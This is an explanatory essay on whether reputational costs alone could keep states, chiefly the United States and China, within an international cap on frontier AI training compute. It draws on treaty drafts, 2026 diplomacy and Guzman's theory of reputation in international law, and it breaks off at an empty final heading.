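# Can reputational costs alone deter defection from international limits on frontier AI training compute?

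## What would a limit on training compute be, and does one exist?

A limit on training compute is an internationally agreed cap on how much arithmetic anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers who fear that more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe have proposed such limits since at least 2023, and some have drafted full treaties. No such limit is in force. As of 4 December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have agreed to talk about the technology's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit training compute.

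If two states agreed to limit training compute, no court or police force could make either of them comply. A common explanation for why states keep such promises is that they want others to believe them the next time. How far that motive would keep them to the limit depends first on exactly what they promised and how they could get around it.

### What the number measures

An AI model of the present kind consists of a great many adjustable numbers, hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the largest models. To train it, a developer runs data through the model and nudges the numbers, again and again, until the outputs improve. Each nudge takes a large amount of adding and multiplying, and computer scientists call one such arithmetic step a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total of these steps over the whole of a model's training. It is easy to confuse this total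 with the speed of a chip, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. The two relate as a distance relates to kilometres per hour. A developer who runs n chips for t seconds, with each chip performing r operations a second, uses a total of

C = n × r × t

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives an example in which sixteen H100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 operations a second per chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would finish in twelve days, and performing 10^26 operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips. MIRI puts the price of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars.

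Anyone who wants to do a large training run soon needs a lot of hardware, which is the main reason compute attracts people who write treaties. Algorithms and data are files that anyone can copy, but chips are physical objects that a state could in principle count in a rival's possession. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit would be checkable because AI chips are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

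MIRI concedes that a limit would ideally apply to capability, but a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, the limit has already failed. Developers can estimate compute before the run begins, and it tracks capability reasonably well, though a model trained on good data with good algorithms can beat one that used more FLOP on bad data with bad algorithms. Developers also improve models after the main training run and get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer before it replies. Nobody has firmly established how much either adds. There is also no settled method of counting training compute, so negotiators would have to write one.

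### Three proposals

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, whose main provision was a global compute cap. States would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military, above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards. Each state would report the locations of its large concentrations of advanced chips, and the parties would meet at least once a year to review the upper threshold. The treaty would have needed only two ratifications to enter into force. It remained a draft and is now largely of historical interest, though later drafters kept its basic structure of a ban above one threshold and supervision above a lower one.

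The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much more detailed. It also prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and neither was at the frontier when the draft appeared. Nobody could train either model again under the draft. People could still use models that existed before the agreement, however large, and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP, so the agreement would roughly freeze the frontier.

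The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. It sets the limit at sixteen because, by the arithmetic above, a developer with that many would need two years to reach the ceiling. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of that size.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that includes nearly every other country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for any of this does not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) kept that acknowledgement when they published the draft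 in conference proceedings the following July under the same title.

The most recent proposal, "Plan A", is a story about the years up to 2040. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. When the plan came out in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries.

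Under the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of when such a pause could hold, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why the planners think this is feasible: only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and all are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The planners estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

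Unlike the two treaty drafts, Plan A sets a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together as they learn more and enforce through control over chips. On the question of whether states would comply, though, readers may treat the proposals alike, because each would require a government to hold back hardware that could put it ahead and to trust that its rival is doing the same.

### Four ways for such an agreement to fail

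The most obvious failure would be for a state to secretly train a model above the ceiling at an undeclared site. Plan A accounts for this by assuming that each side will hide the 1.5% of chips that nobody can trace. According to Astral Codex Ten, its planners estimate that a project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Their estimate depends on how much the hidden project can learn from better algorithms developed elsewhere.

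A state might also violate the limit by openly training above the ceiling, perhaps claiming an emergency or accusing the other side of having cheated first. The other parties would not need inspectors to detect the violation, and the outcome would depend on how they responded.

Lawful withdrawal differs from cheating because it breaks no promise. A government gives notice under a withdrawal clause, such as the one in the 2023 draft, waits out the notice period and is then free to train above the limit. Its rivals may end up as exposed as if it had cheated.

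Finally, a state can stay under the number while its models go on getting better. This needs no bad faith at all, and it is the main reason why a compute limit ages. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that more recent data point to a faster fall. If the factor of three holds, a run of size C will buy, t years from now, what a run of

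C × 3^t

buys today. Two years after signature, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore admit models that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more than the estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. After a little over four years the factor reaches 100, and a run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, would match a run at the original ceiling. The drafts themselves illustrate the point. Miotti and Wasil chose 10^24 in 2023 and Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 in 2025, but on this trend the later ceiling is about nine times as permissive as the earlier one was when it was written.

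The extrapolation is uncertain because the trend comes from years of unrestricted research, and an agreement might slow it. Negotiators would still need some remedy, and the two obvious ones both have drawbacks. They could keep lowering the limit, as the annual review in the 2023 draft would allow. But a lower limit is harder to police because, as MIRI points out, 100,000 chips performing a 10^26 run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips performing a 10^24 run. Or they could restrict the research, as the MIRI draft does by allowing monitored runs to use only algorithms from before the agreement. Inspectors would then have to look for newer algorithms as well as hardware.

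Even with both remedies, MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms of the day, and that no illicit research will make 10^22 FLOP enough. Astral Codex Ten argues that once a dangerous model can be trained on a university department's hardware, countries that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A's planners therefore want to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

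These failures differ in ways that matter for reputation. A government that secretly trains a forbidden model has broken its word, even if nobody finds out, but one that withdraws after giving notice, or improves its algorithms under a treaty that doesn't cover them, can truthfully say it has kept its word.

### Where diplomacy stands

Talks on AI between the United States and China have moved quickly in 2026, but not towards a compute limit. In May, after President Donald Trump's state visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Their teams discussed AI again in September, shortly before President Xi Jinping came to Washington, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

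At the Washington summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communication about AI incidents. The White House and Chinese government texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely match except in the name of the technology, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence" or SI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

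Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel, described the American aims in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The quoted remarks contain no commitment to restrict or slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By 4 December, no report had emerged that the November round had taken place.

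Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the meeting produced the closest thing so far to a substantive restraint. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

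The Shenzhen understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so a government could honour it fully and still train the largest model in history. Bessent did not suggest that it would reduce the competition, and he said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead, Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

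Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A treaty capping training compute would be hard to reconcile with that opposition, and it would go well beyond any guardrails or regulations he has described.

Some of the pressure for restraint now comes from the companies. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic, a leading American developer, said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI argued for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed federal legislation. A Chinese-language overview, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*,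 says he considered both a legal cap on the compute that companies use to raise capabilities and a ban on training models past a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the ban. So even a prominent advocate of a slower pace doubts that compute is the right quantity to limit by law. His proposal would bind American companies, but it leaves open what China or any other state would do.

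A compute limit between states therefore exists only in drafts, written for parties that are expected to distrust each other.

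## How does a reputational cost deter a state from breaking a promise?

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, has made one of the fullest cases that reputation can lead states to keep their promises. He accepts the premise of sceptics of international law that states are rational and selfish, but argues that such states will still often keep their word. In *Opening Comments on How International Law Works* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, he summarises his book *How International Law Works* and attributes compliance to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation.

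Thompson, a political scientist at Ohio State University, defines reciprocity, retaliation and reputation by what a state fears or needs. Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop cooperating in return. Under a compute limit, if China trained a model above the ceiling, the United States might do the same. Retaliation is the fear of punishment, such as tariffs or a ban on chip sales. Reputation is the need to look trustworthy, so that other states will make agreements with it in future.

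Guzman gives reputation the most space, partly because punishment and reciprocity work badly in agreements among many states. Punishment also hurts the punisher. A government that bans chip sales, for example, loses the revenue. Each government would therefore rather leave the job to another, and a state that is thinking of cheating may doubt that anyone will do it. Under a compute limit, reciprocity would mean answering one forbidden training run with another, which would restart the race that the parties had agreed to stop. But a government loses nothing by trusting a violator less. In the Opinio Juris post, Guzman suggests that reputation may therefore produce cooperation that would otherwise be impossible on problems such as climate change.

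### From a broken promise to a worse bargain

When a state makes a promise it pledges its reputation as collateral, as Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, puts it. A borrower with a valuable house can borrow more against it, and a state known for keeping its word even when that is expensive can get more in exchange for its next promise. His example is an agreement between the United States and Russia to reduce their nuclear stockpiles. If Russia broke it, governments around the world would notice, and Russia would pay in its dealings with all of them. (The United States would gain almost nothing from Russia's loss, which is one reason why negotiators hesitate to raise the reputational stakes.)

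A reputational cost deters a state from breaking a promise only if other governments learn of the violation, trust the violator's promises less as a result, and then offer it less in later negotiations or refuse to deal with it at all. The state must also foresee all this, and care about it, when it is tempted to break the promise.

Guzman (2005), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains how other governments revise their estimate of the most a state would give up to keep its word. They start with a higher estimate for a state with a good reputation than for one with a bad reputation. Guzman assumes that they also know what the state would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose the two estimates are 6 and 2, and the gain is 4. Observers then expect only the trusted state to comply, so they think worse of it if it breaks its word, and better of the distrusted state if it complies.

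Observers learn nothing new about a state when it does what they expected. Guzman writes that Iceland and Lesotho could sign a treaty not to invade each other, and nobody would trust either of them more for honouring it. Similarly, if the gain from breaking a promise were 8, observers would expect even the trusted state to break it, so its reputation would not suffer when it did. The reputational penalty in Guzman's model therefore disappears once the temptation is large enough, and he accepts that such temptations are more frequent in national security than in trade.

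A state's decision whether to join a treaty can also affect its reputation. In *Reputation, Human Rights, and Humanitarian Law, A Response to Roger Alford* (Opinio Juris, 2008), Guzman argues that Switzerland earned no reputation for compliance by joining the International Criminal Court if nobody thought it would ever violate the court's rules. By that logic, a country without large AI developers would gain no trust by accepting a ceiling on training compute, while the United States or China might gain a good deal. Guzman also thinks the United States damaged its reputation for cooperation, as distinct from its reputation for compliance, when it refused to join the court and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A government that declined to sign a compute limit would have broken no promise, but others might still conclude that it was a poor partner for agreements on AI.

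### When keeping the promise pays

If two states dealt with each other only once, and nobody else was watching, breaking the agreement couldn't spoil a later bargain. Each would do better by breaking it, whatever the other did. Guzman notes that without an enforcer, states can cooperate only if they face this choice repeatedly. Game theorists have a standard way to calculate how much temptation a state will then resist.

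Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, q the chance that others find out, and v the value of the cooperation that the state would then lose each year. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state gives to next year compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A state that loses v every year from next year onwards therefore loses, in today's terms,

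v × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = v × δ/(1 − δ)

It pays this price only if others find out, so it will comply if

G ≤ q × v × δ/(1 − δ)

If v is 1, representing the value of one year of the cooperation at stake, and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 when the state is certain to be found out (q = 1). The state will then resist any gain worth up to nine years of cooperation. If the chance of discovery is only 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 2.7. A gain of 5 would then easily tempt the state, though it would not if the state expected certain discovery.

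The bound rises in proportion to q and v, but it is much more sensitive to δ, at least when δ is close to 1. If discovery is certain, the bound is 4v for a state with δ = 0.8 and 19v for a state with δ = 0.95. A patient state will therefore resist temptations several times as large as a moderately impatient one will, even if both have the same amount of cooperation to lose.

The probability q is the chance that a given government comes to believe the violation happened, which can be lower than the chance that a rival's spies discover it. Guzman notes that third parties often cannot see what a state has done, and that without a neutral adjudicator the injured state cannot credibly show them who was at fault. Suppose the United States had a 60% chance of discovering a secret Chinese training run and, if it did, a 50% chance of persuading other governments that the run had happened. Then q would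 be 0.6 for China's dealings with the United States and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for its dealings with those other governments.

### One reputation or several?

The size of v depends on how many of the state's partners would trust it less after a violation, and for which kinds of agreement. In the traditional theory, a state has a single reputation, so violating one agreement hurts its reputation in all of them. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, disagree. They imagine an employer who hires a teenager to build a website and finds that he can barely program. If she hardly knows him, she may also drop her plan to have him house-sit while she is abroad. If she has known him since childhood and he has always been reliable, she will only stop trusting him with programming.

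Downs and Jones observe that the cost of keeping a promise varies from year to year, and for different reasons in different treaties. A mild recession may make it harder for a government to repay its loans but no harder to comply with an agreement on pesticides. A government will also keep an agreement it values highly through a bad year, but abandon one it values little. Downs and Jones conclude that a breach should lower trust in the violator only in agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke.

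They give three examples that are hard to reconcile with a state having a single reputation, though the examples illustrate the claim rather than test it. Officials at the United Nations knew the United States as a country behind on its dues, while officials at NATO knew it as one that paid its bills, and neither group had much reason to average the two. American and European governments quarrelled over the banana trade while cooperating against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, an American policy maker lamented the damage to his country's credibility, but Germany did not need to be reassured that the United States would still defend it.

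If this objection is right, v is smaller in the condition above. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year, with 0.6 from trade, 0.3 from security and 0.1 from everything else. If a breach damaged trust only in security agreements, v would be 0.3 and the bound would fall from 9 to 2.7, even if the breach were certain to be discovered. With a 30% chance of discovery, the bound would be 0.81, which is less than the value of one year's cooperation.

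Reputation is probably a stronger deterrent for a compute limit than for many other agreements. Downs and Jones expect it to have the most effect in trade and security, because the shocks that upset those agreements tend to affect other fields too, and the least in environmental regulation and human rights. By their reasoning about value, if a government broke an agreement it was thought to prize above nearly all others, its partners in lesser agreements would also have reason to worry, at least where similar pressures applied. But the pressure to break a compute limit would come from the prospect of a military or commercial lead in AI, which has little bearing on whether a government would keep a fisheries agreement.

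Guzman replies that separate reputations make the effect stronger in some fields as well as weaker in others. If other governments judge the United States as a trading partner only by its conduct in trade, each trade violation counts for more than it would if they judged its conduct overall. A country that hopes for further trade agreements then has a stronger reason to honour those it has. This is a good defence of reputation in general, but it applies to a compute limit only if the parties expect valuable agreements in the same field, and so far the United States and China have agreed on very little in AI. A violator would have more to lose if others took the breach as evidence about its conduct in arms control or the technology trade.

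Guzman also expects some of the damage to spread to the state's other agreements. In a passage from his book that Brewster (2009) quotes in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, he compares a violation to a stone dropped in a lake, whose ripples weaken as they move outward. Brewster doubts that the damage has to spread at all. If a Green party won an election, the new government might break a trade agreement that restricted environmental rules, and other states could reasonably expect it to be more faithful to environmental treaties than its predecessor. They would have learned that the state's policies had changed, but not that it had no respect for promises.

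Brewster's more serious objection, for a compute limit, concerns public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Guzman thinks reputation can sustain treaties that protect such goods. Brewster answers that the usual reputational penalty, exclusion from later agreements, makes no sense when an agreement depends on everyone taking part. If a country missed its targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the other members would only harm the climate by shutting it out of the next treaty, and she says the same of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Excluding China from an AI agreement because it had broken the last one would leave it free to train models with as much compute as it liked.

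The other parties could punish a violator elsewhere, for instance by refusing to sell it chips or by blocking a trade deal, but Downs and Jones do not count that as a reputational cost. Governments that have lost trust in a state will pull back where its next breach would hurt them most, whereas governments that want to coerce it will pull back where that hurts the state most. By this test, the sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspections were coercion. Cutting off a state's chip imports after it broke a compute limit would probably be coercion too, so an estimate of what reputation can do alone has to leave such losses out of v.

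*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the Washington University Global Studies Law Review, also offers an argument for a larger v. It objects to counting only the treaties that a violator can no longer join, and proposes an additional security cost, because a violation can become a focal point around which other states identify a threat. If a government secretly trained a forbidden model, its neighbours might arm or form alliances because they feared what it would do next. That response would result from what they had learned about the government, although it is harder to separate from retaliation than a lost treaty is.

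Deterrence also depends on how long the loss lasts. The infinite sum in the condition applies only if other states never forgive the violation. Game theorists call a threat to end cooperation permanently after one violation the grim strategy, and Downs and Jones find few if any cases in which states have carried it out. They describe a group of oil producers who agree to abandon their production limits forever if anyone cheats. One does, and the limits collapse. Years later, the cheating country's president points out that it has already lost more than it gained and that everyone would be better off restoring the limits. The others would benefit from agreeing, so the original threat was not fully credible. The example concerns punishment within a treaty, but a government that shuns a useful partner also loses the benefits of cooperation. If trust returned after five years, the state in the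 worked example would resist gains of up to about 3.7 instead of 9.

Downs and Jones also draw on a model by the economist Joel Sobel, in which a player builds a good reputation while the stakes are low and exploits it when they are high. Under a compute limit, G would be unlikely to stay constant. A government might comply for years while a forbidden training run offered little benefit, then reconsider when a new method made such a run far more useful. The condition would have to hold even when G was highest, and a long record of compliance when G was lower would be weak evidence that it did.

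### Whose reputation is it?

States outlast the governments that decide whether to break promises. Brewster argues that these governments will therefore give the state's reputation less weight than a hypothetical long-lived state would. A government with two years left that cared about nothing after that would count only the first two terms of the sum, 0.9 and 0.81. Its bound would be 1.71, compared with 9 for the state, and a 30% chance of discovery would lower that 1.71 to about 0.5.

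Governments often don't know when they will lose power, and a lower δ can represent this uncertainty. A ruler who sees a one-in-five chance of losing power each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, in effect multiplies a δ of 0.9 by 0.8, giving 0.72 and a bound of about 2.6. Brewster does not think that a leader who governed for a long time necessarily expected to do so. Gerhard Schröder, for example, governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose in 2002. Looking at the party instead of the leader doesn't solve the problem, because a party may last longer but must also win elections. A dictator may care a great deal about his country's standing in twenty years when his support is firm, but hardly at all in a crisis. A compute limit would have to survive such changes. Plan A's agreement would have to last about eleven years, under at least two American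 presidents.

Brewster's objection is somewhat weaker when the gain from breaking the promise also comes late. If a secret project took more than a decade to pay off, as Plan A's planners expect, a president who discounts everything after the next election would discount that gain too, and would have little reason to start the project. The objection applies much better to an open violation with quick results, or to a secret project that an earlier government had almost finished.

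Other governments also know that leaders change, so how long they hold a breach against a state depends on what they blame for it. Brewster gives the example of the American detentions at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the country's reputation for compliance. If foreign governments blamed the Bush administration's view of acceptable policy, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, it might take constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

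Deterrence can be weakened whether observers blame a breach on one government or on the state itself. If they blame the government, the reputational cost may end when it leaves office. If they blame the state, the reputation lasts, but no single government can improve or damage it much, so each has less reason to protect it. Brewster suggests that such a reputation helps to predict compliance without causing it. The reputational cost would be greatest if observers thought that a government's conduct revealed something lasting about its country but could still change their minds.

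Governments also answer to domestic groups that do not share the gains and losses equally. *State Reputation as a Public Good* treats a reputation for compliance as a public good among a country's diverse interests. If it is one, an AI developer or a defence ministry that wanted a larger model would have a strong reason to press for it, while the many exporters, banks and diplomats who benefit from the country's good name would each have only a small reason to resist. A leader who listened to whoever pressed hardest would act on a lower v than the country as a whole would bear.

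### Breaches that others excuse or admire

Even a discovered breach may do little damage to a state's reputation if other governments think the state had a good reason. Guzman gives the example of a state that neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials. Other states learn nothing about how it will behave in peacetime, so its reputation does not change. Breaking an obsolete treaty that everyone expects the parties to ignore also leaves a state's reputation unchanged, and breaking a treaty that has lost part of its purpose does less damage than it once would have. A fixed ceiling on training compute could easily lose its purpose in this way. If better algorithms made a forbidden level of capability achievable with less compute than the limit allows, a government that trained a model slightly above the limit could say that the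 limit no longer served its purpose, and others might agree.

Nearly all states that violate international rules offer a justification, and Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that accused states choose their response to limit the damage to their reputation. Morse and Pratt contrast Sweden, a strong supporter of human rights that gave a legally dubious defence of its conduct, with Kyrgyzstan, which has a record of corruption and weak rule of law but appealed to principle and its international commitments. Zimmermann (2025), in *Self-Presentation in International Law*, also connects a state's reputation with how it interprets the rules. A compute limit would leave much open to interpretation, including how to count training compute. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of exceeding the main ceiling might claim that some of the compute fell under the separate allowance for post-training.

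A state may even win admirers by breaking a rule. An independent commission called NATO's bombing of Serbia during the Kosovo conflict "illegal but legitimate", which Brewster cites to show that breaking the law can still be good conduct. If the United States exceeded a compute limit because it believed that China had already done so in secret, its allies might well approve. Others might come to see it as tough, a reputation that is sometimes useful. In the condition, an excuse that others accept brings v closer to zero. Admiration could push v below zero, giving the state a reputational reason to break its promise.

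Guzman does not deny any of this, but he answers that nobody claims a reputation for compliance outweighs everything else. He argues that a state that would gain only slightly by breaking its word may keep it for the sake of later agreements, even if it also wants to look tough. This is convincing, but it shows only that reputation can tip a close decision. If an agreement relied on reputation alone, the reputational loss from defecting would have to outweigh everything a state stood to gain by it.

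The condition above cannot be used to predict whether a state will comply unless v is measured independently of what the state does. Otherwise, one could conclude after the fact that v was large if the state complied and small if it did not. Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, criticizes scholars for treating reputation as an error term that makes their theories fit whatever states do. When President George W. Bush raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of world trade rules, Brewster writes, Guzman's theory was compatible with almost any consequence. The United States might have lost credibility in trade, security and human rights for several administrations, or only in agreements about politically sensitive goods such as steel and textiles. To forecast what a state would do under a compute limit, one would have to estimate v from what past violators actually lost.

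## Why do states choose weaker commitments than they could write?

Two governments that wanted a limit on training compute to last could sign a binding treaty instead of issuing a joint statement, let a neutral tribunal name whoever cheated, and admit inspectors to each other's data centres. Any of these steps would raise the reputational cost of a breach, because other governments would be more likely to hear of it and believe it. But states often take none of them. Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, surveyed 100 treaties registered with the United Nations and found that only 20 required the parties to take their disputes to a neutral third party.

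Guzman thinks that governments weaken their promises on purpose, because one state's loss of reputation does the others almost no good. He first made this argument about tribunals and later extended it to treaty design in general, in the article that compares reputation to collateral. The *European Journal of International Law* published the final version in 2005, but the figures below come from his September 2003 draft.

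### A penalty that nobody collects

Suppose a supplier breaks a contract with a factory, and a court orders the supplier to pay damages. The factory gains what the supplier loses, so the two together are no poorer, apart from legal fees. Guzman points out that firms can therefore agree to damages without reducing the total value they expect from the contract. A state that breaks a treaty rarely pays damages. Instead, it loses reputation, which no other state gains. The injured state learns whom to distrust, but so does every other government, and the injured state's share of that benefit is small.

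Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call both reputational penalties and retaliation negative-sum. Retaliation harms both the state that imposes it and the state that suffers it. Reciprocity can be an exception, since a party that stops complying because the other has cheated is freed from the burden of its own promise. Under a compute limit, though, it would gain only a place in the renewed race.

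Negotiators would accept a wasteful penalty if they were sure it would never be imposed, but Guzman assumes they are not sure. In his account, a stronger text changes nothing when the parties would have complied anyway. When it deters a state from cheating, both parties gain. But some violations will happen however strong the text is, and the parties then lose more than they would have under a weak one. Guzman reasons that if governments choose weak terms, they must expect this extra loss to outweigh the benefit of extra compliance.

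### When a tribunal is worth having

In Guzman's numerical example, two states make an environmental agreement. Each earns 5 if both comply and nothing if both violate. Without a tribunal the chance of compliance is 50%, so each state expects

0.5 × 5 = 2.5

Now suppose they add a clause that lets either of them take the other before a tribunal, and that a state loses 2 in reputation if the tribunal finds against it. If the clause raises the chance of compliance to 60%, each state expects

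0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2

The states comply more often but are still worse off. If the clause raises the chance to 70%, each state's expected payoff is 2.9, and they should include it.

The break-even point lies where 5p − 2(1 − p) = 2.5, which gives p = 4.5/7, or about 64%. The clause therefore has to raise compliance by a little over 14 percentage points to be worth including. More generally, if cooperation is worth P to each state, the reputational loss is R and the chance of compliance without the clause is p₀, the clause must raise that chance by more than

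R × (1 − p₀) / (P + R)

Doubling the loss to 4 raises the required increase in compliance to 22 percentage points, so a heavier penalty is better only if it prevents enough additional violations. If the states would have complied 90% of the time anyway, an increase of less than 3 points is enough. States that already trust each other can therefore accept strong terms in return for a small increase in compliance, whereas rivals that expect cheating, as the United States and China would, need a much larger one.

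For simplicity, the example assumes that the two states always violate together, so both lose 2. This assumption favours weak terms. If only one state cheated, they would lose less in total, and a smaller rise in compliance would justify the clause.

Adding a tribunal clause to a compute limit would be unlikely to raise compliance even slightly. Guzman argues that tribunals add little compliance when the stakes are high, because a reputational loss is then too small to change the decision. In his example, a clause that raised compliance from 50% to only 53% would lower each state's expected payoff from 2.5 to about 1.7. He argues that a government can ignore a ruling, so it risks only its reputation and whatever sanctions follow. He therefore rejects the usual explanation that states refuse to let judges decide matters too important to lose. On his account, Washington and Beijing would leave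 a tribunal out of a compute limit because it would deter so few violations.

A tribunal would also make mistakes, particularly if it had to rely on secret intelligence and a disputed method of counting FLOP. Guzman assumes that other governments know how often it errs and discount its rulings accordingly. If it blames the wrong party a quarter of the time, the party it rules against suffers three quarters of the full reputational loss and the other party suffers the remaining quarter. On average, a guilty state therefore bears five eighths of the loss and an innocent one three eighths. Their combined loss is the same as with a perfect tribunal, but the violator bears less of it and the victim bears some.

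Both governments would have to consent to the tribunal clause, and one might expect to need it more than the other. A state that thought itself more likely to break the ceiling, perhaps because it was behind and wanted to catch up, would have more to lose from a tribunal. Guzman expects such a state to refuse unless the other side compensates it, and compensation is often hard to negotiate. Refusing might also make others trust it somewhat less, since in his model a government that accepts a tribunal signals that it means to comply.

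Guzman also dismisses some writers' view that states avoid tribunals because they dislike risk, but this explanation deserves more weight for a compute limit. He argues that a state makes so many agreements that a bad result in one hardly matters, much as an investor with many shares can bear the failure of one company. But a government that believed superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage could not offset a loss under a compute limit with gains from agreements on fishing or trade. Guzman also notes that a tribunal may reduce risk, because it makes the other side more likely to comply. That is probably the better answer for a compute limit, though it holds only if the tribunal deters violations.

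### Watering down the promise

Governments can also reduce the expected loss by promising less. An agreement's depth is the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, a definition Guzman takes from the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. He illustrates a loss of depth with an agreement between the United States and India on call centres. India trains telephone staff, and the United States pays for some of the training and allows American firms to employ them. The American government worries that voters will want the jobs at home and that it may have to break the agreement.

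Guzman supposes that the best terms are worth 100 to the two countries together, that there is a 50% chance of an American violation, and that a violation would cost the United States 30 in reputation. The agreement is then worth

100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85

If the countries drop some of the American funding, the agreement yields only 95, but the chance of a violation falls to 10%:

95 − 0.1 × 30 = 92

States choose the weaker terms, although the stronger ones would have been better if everyone had kept to them. With these probabilities, the weaker terms are preferable if they yield more than 88.

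The parties to a compute limit could make a similar exchange by raising the ceiling, exempting military models or postponing the start. They could also keep the ceiling and reduce inspections. Guzman argues that monitoring works much like a tribunal, since it deters some violations and increases the violator's losses from the others. But he leaves out that monitoring might also warn the compliant state early enough to protect itself, which would matter a great deal under a compute limit.

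### If a violation destroys the benefit

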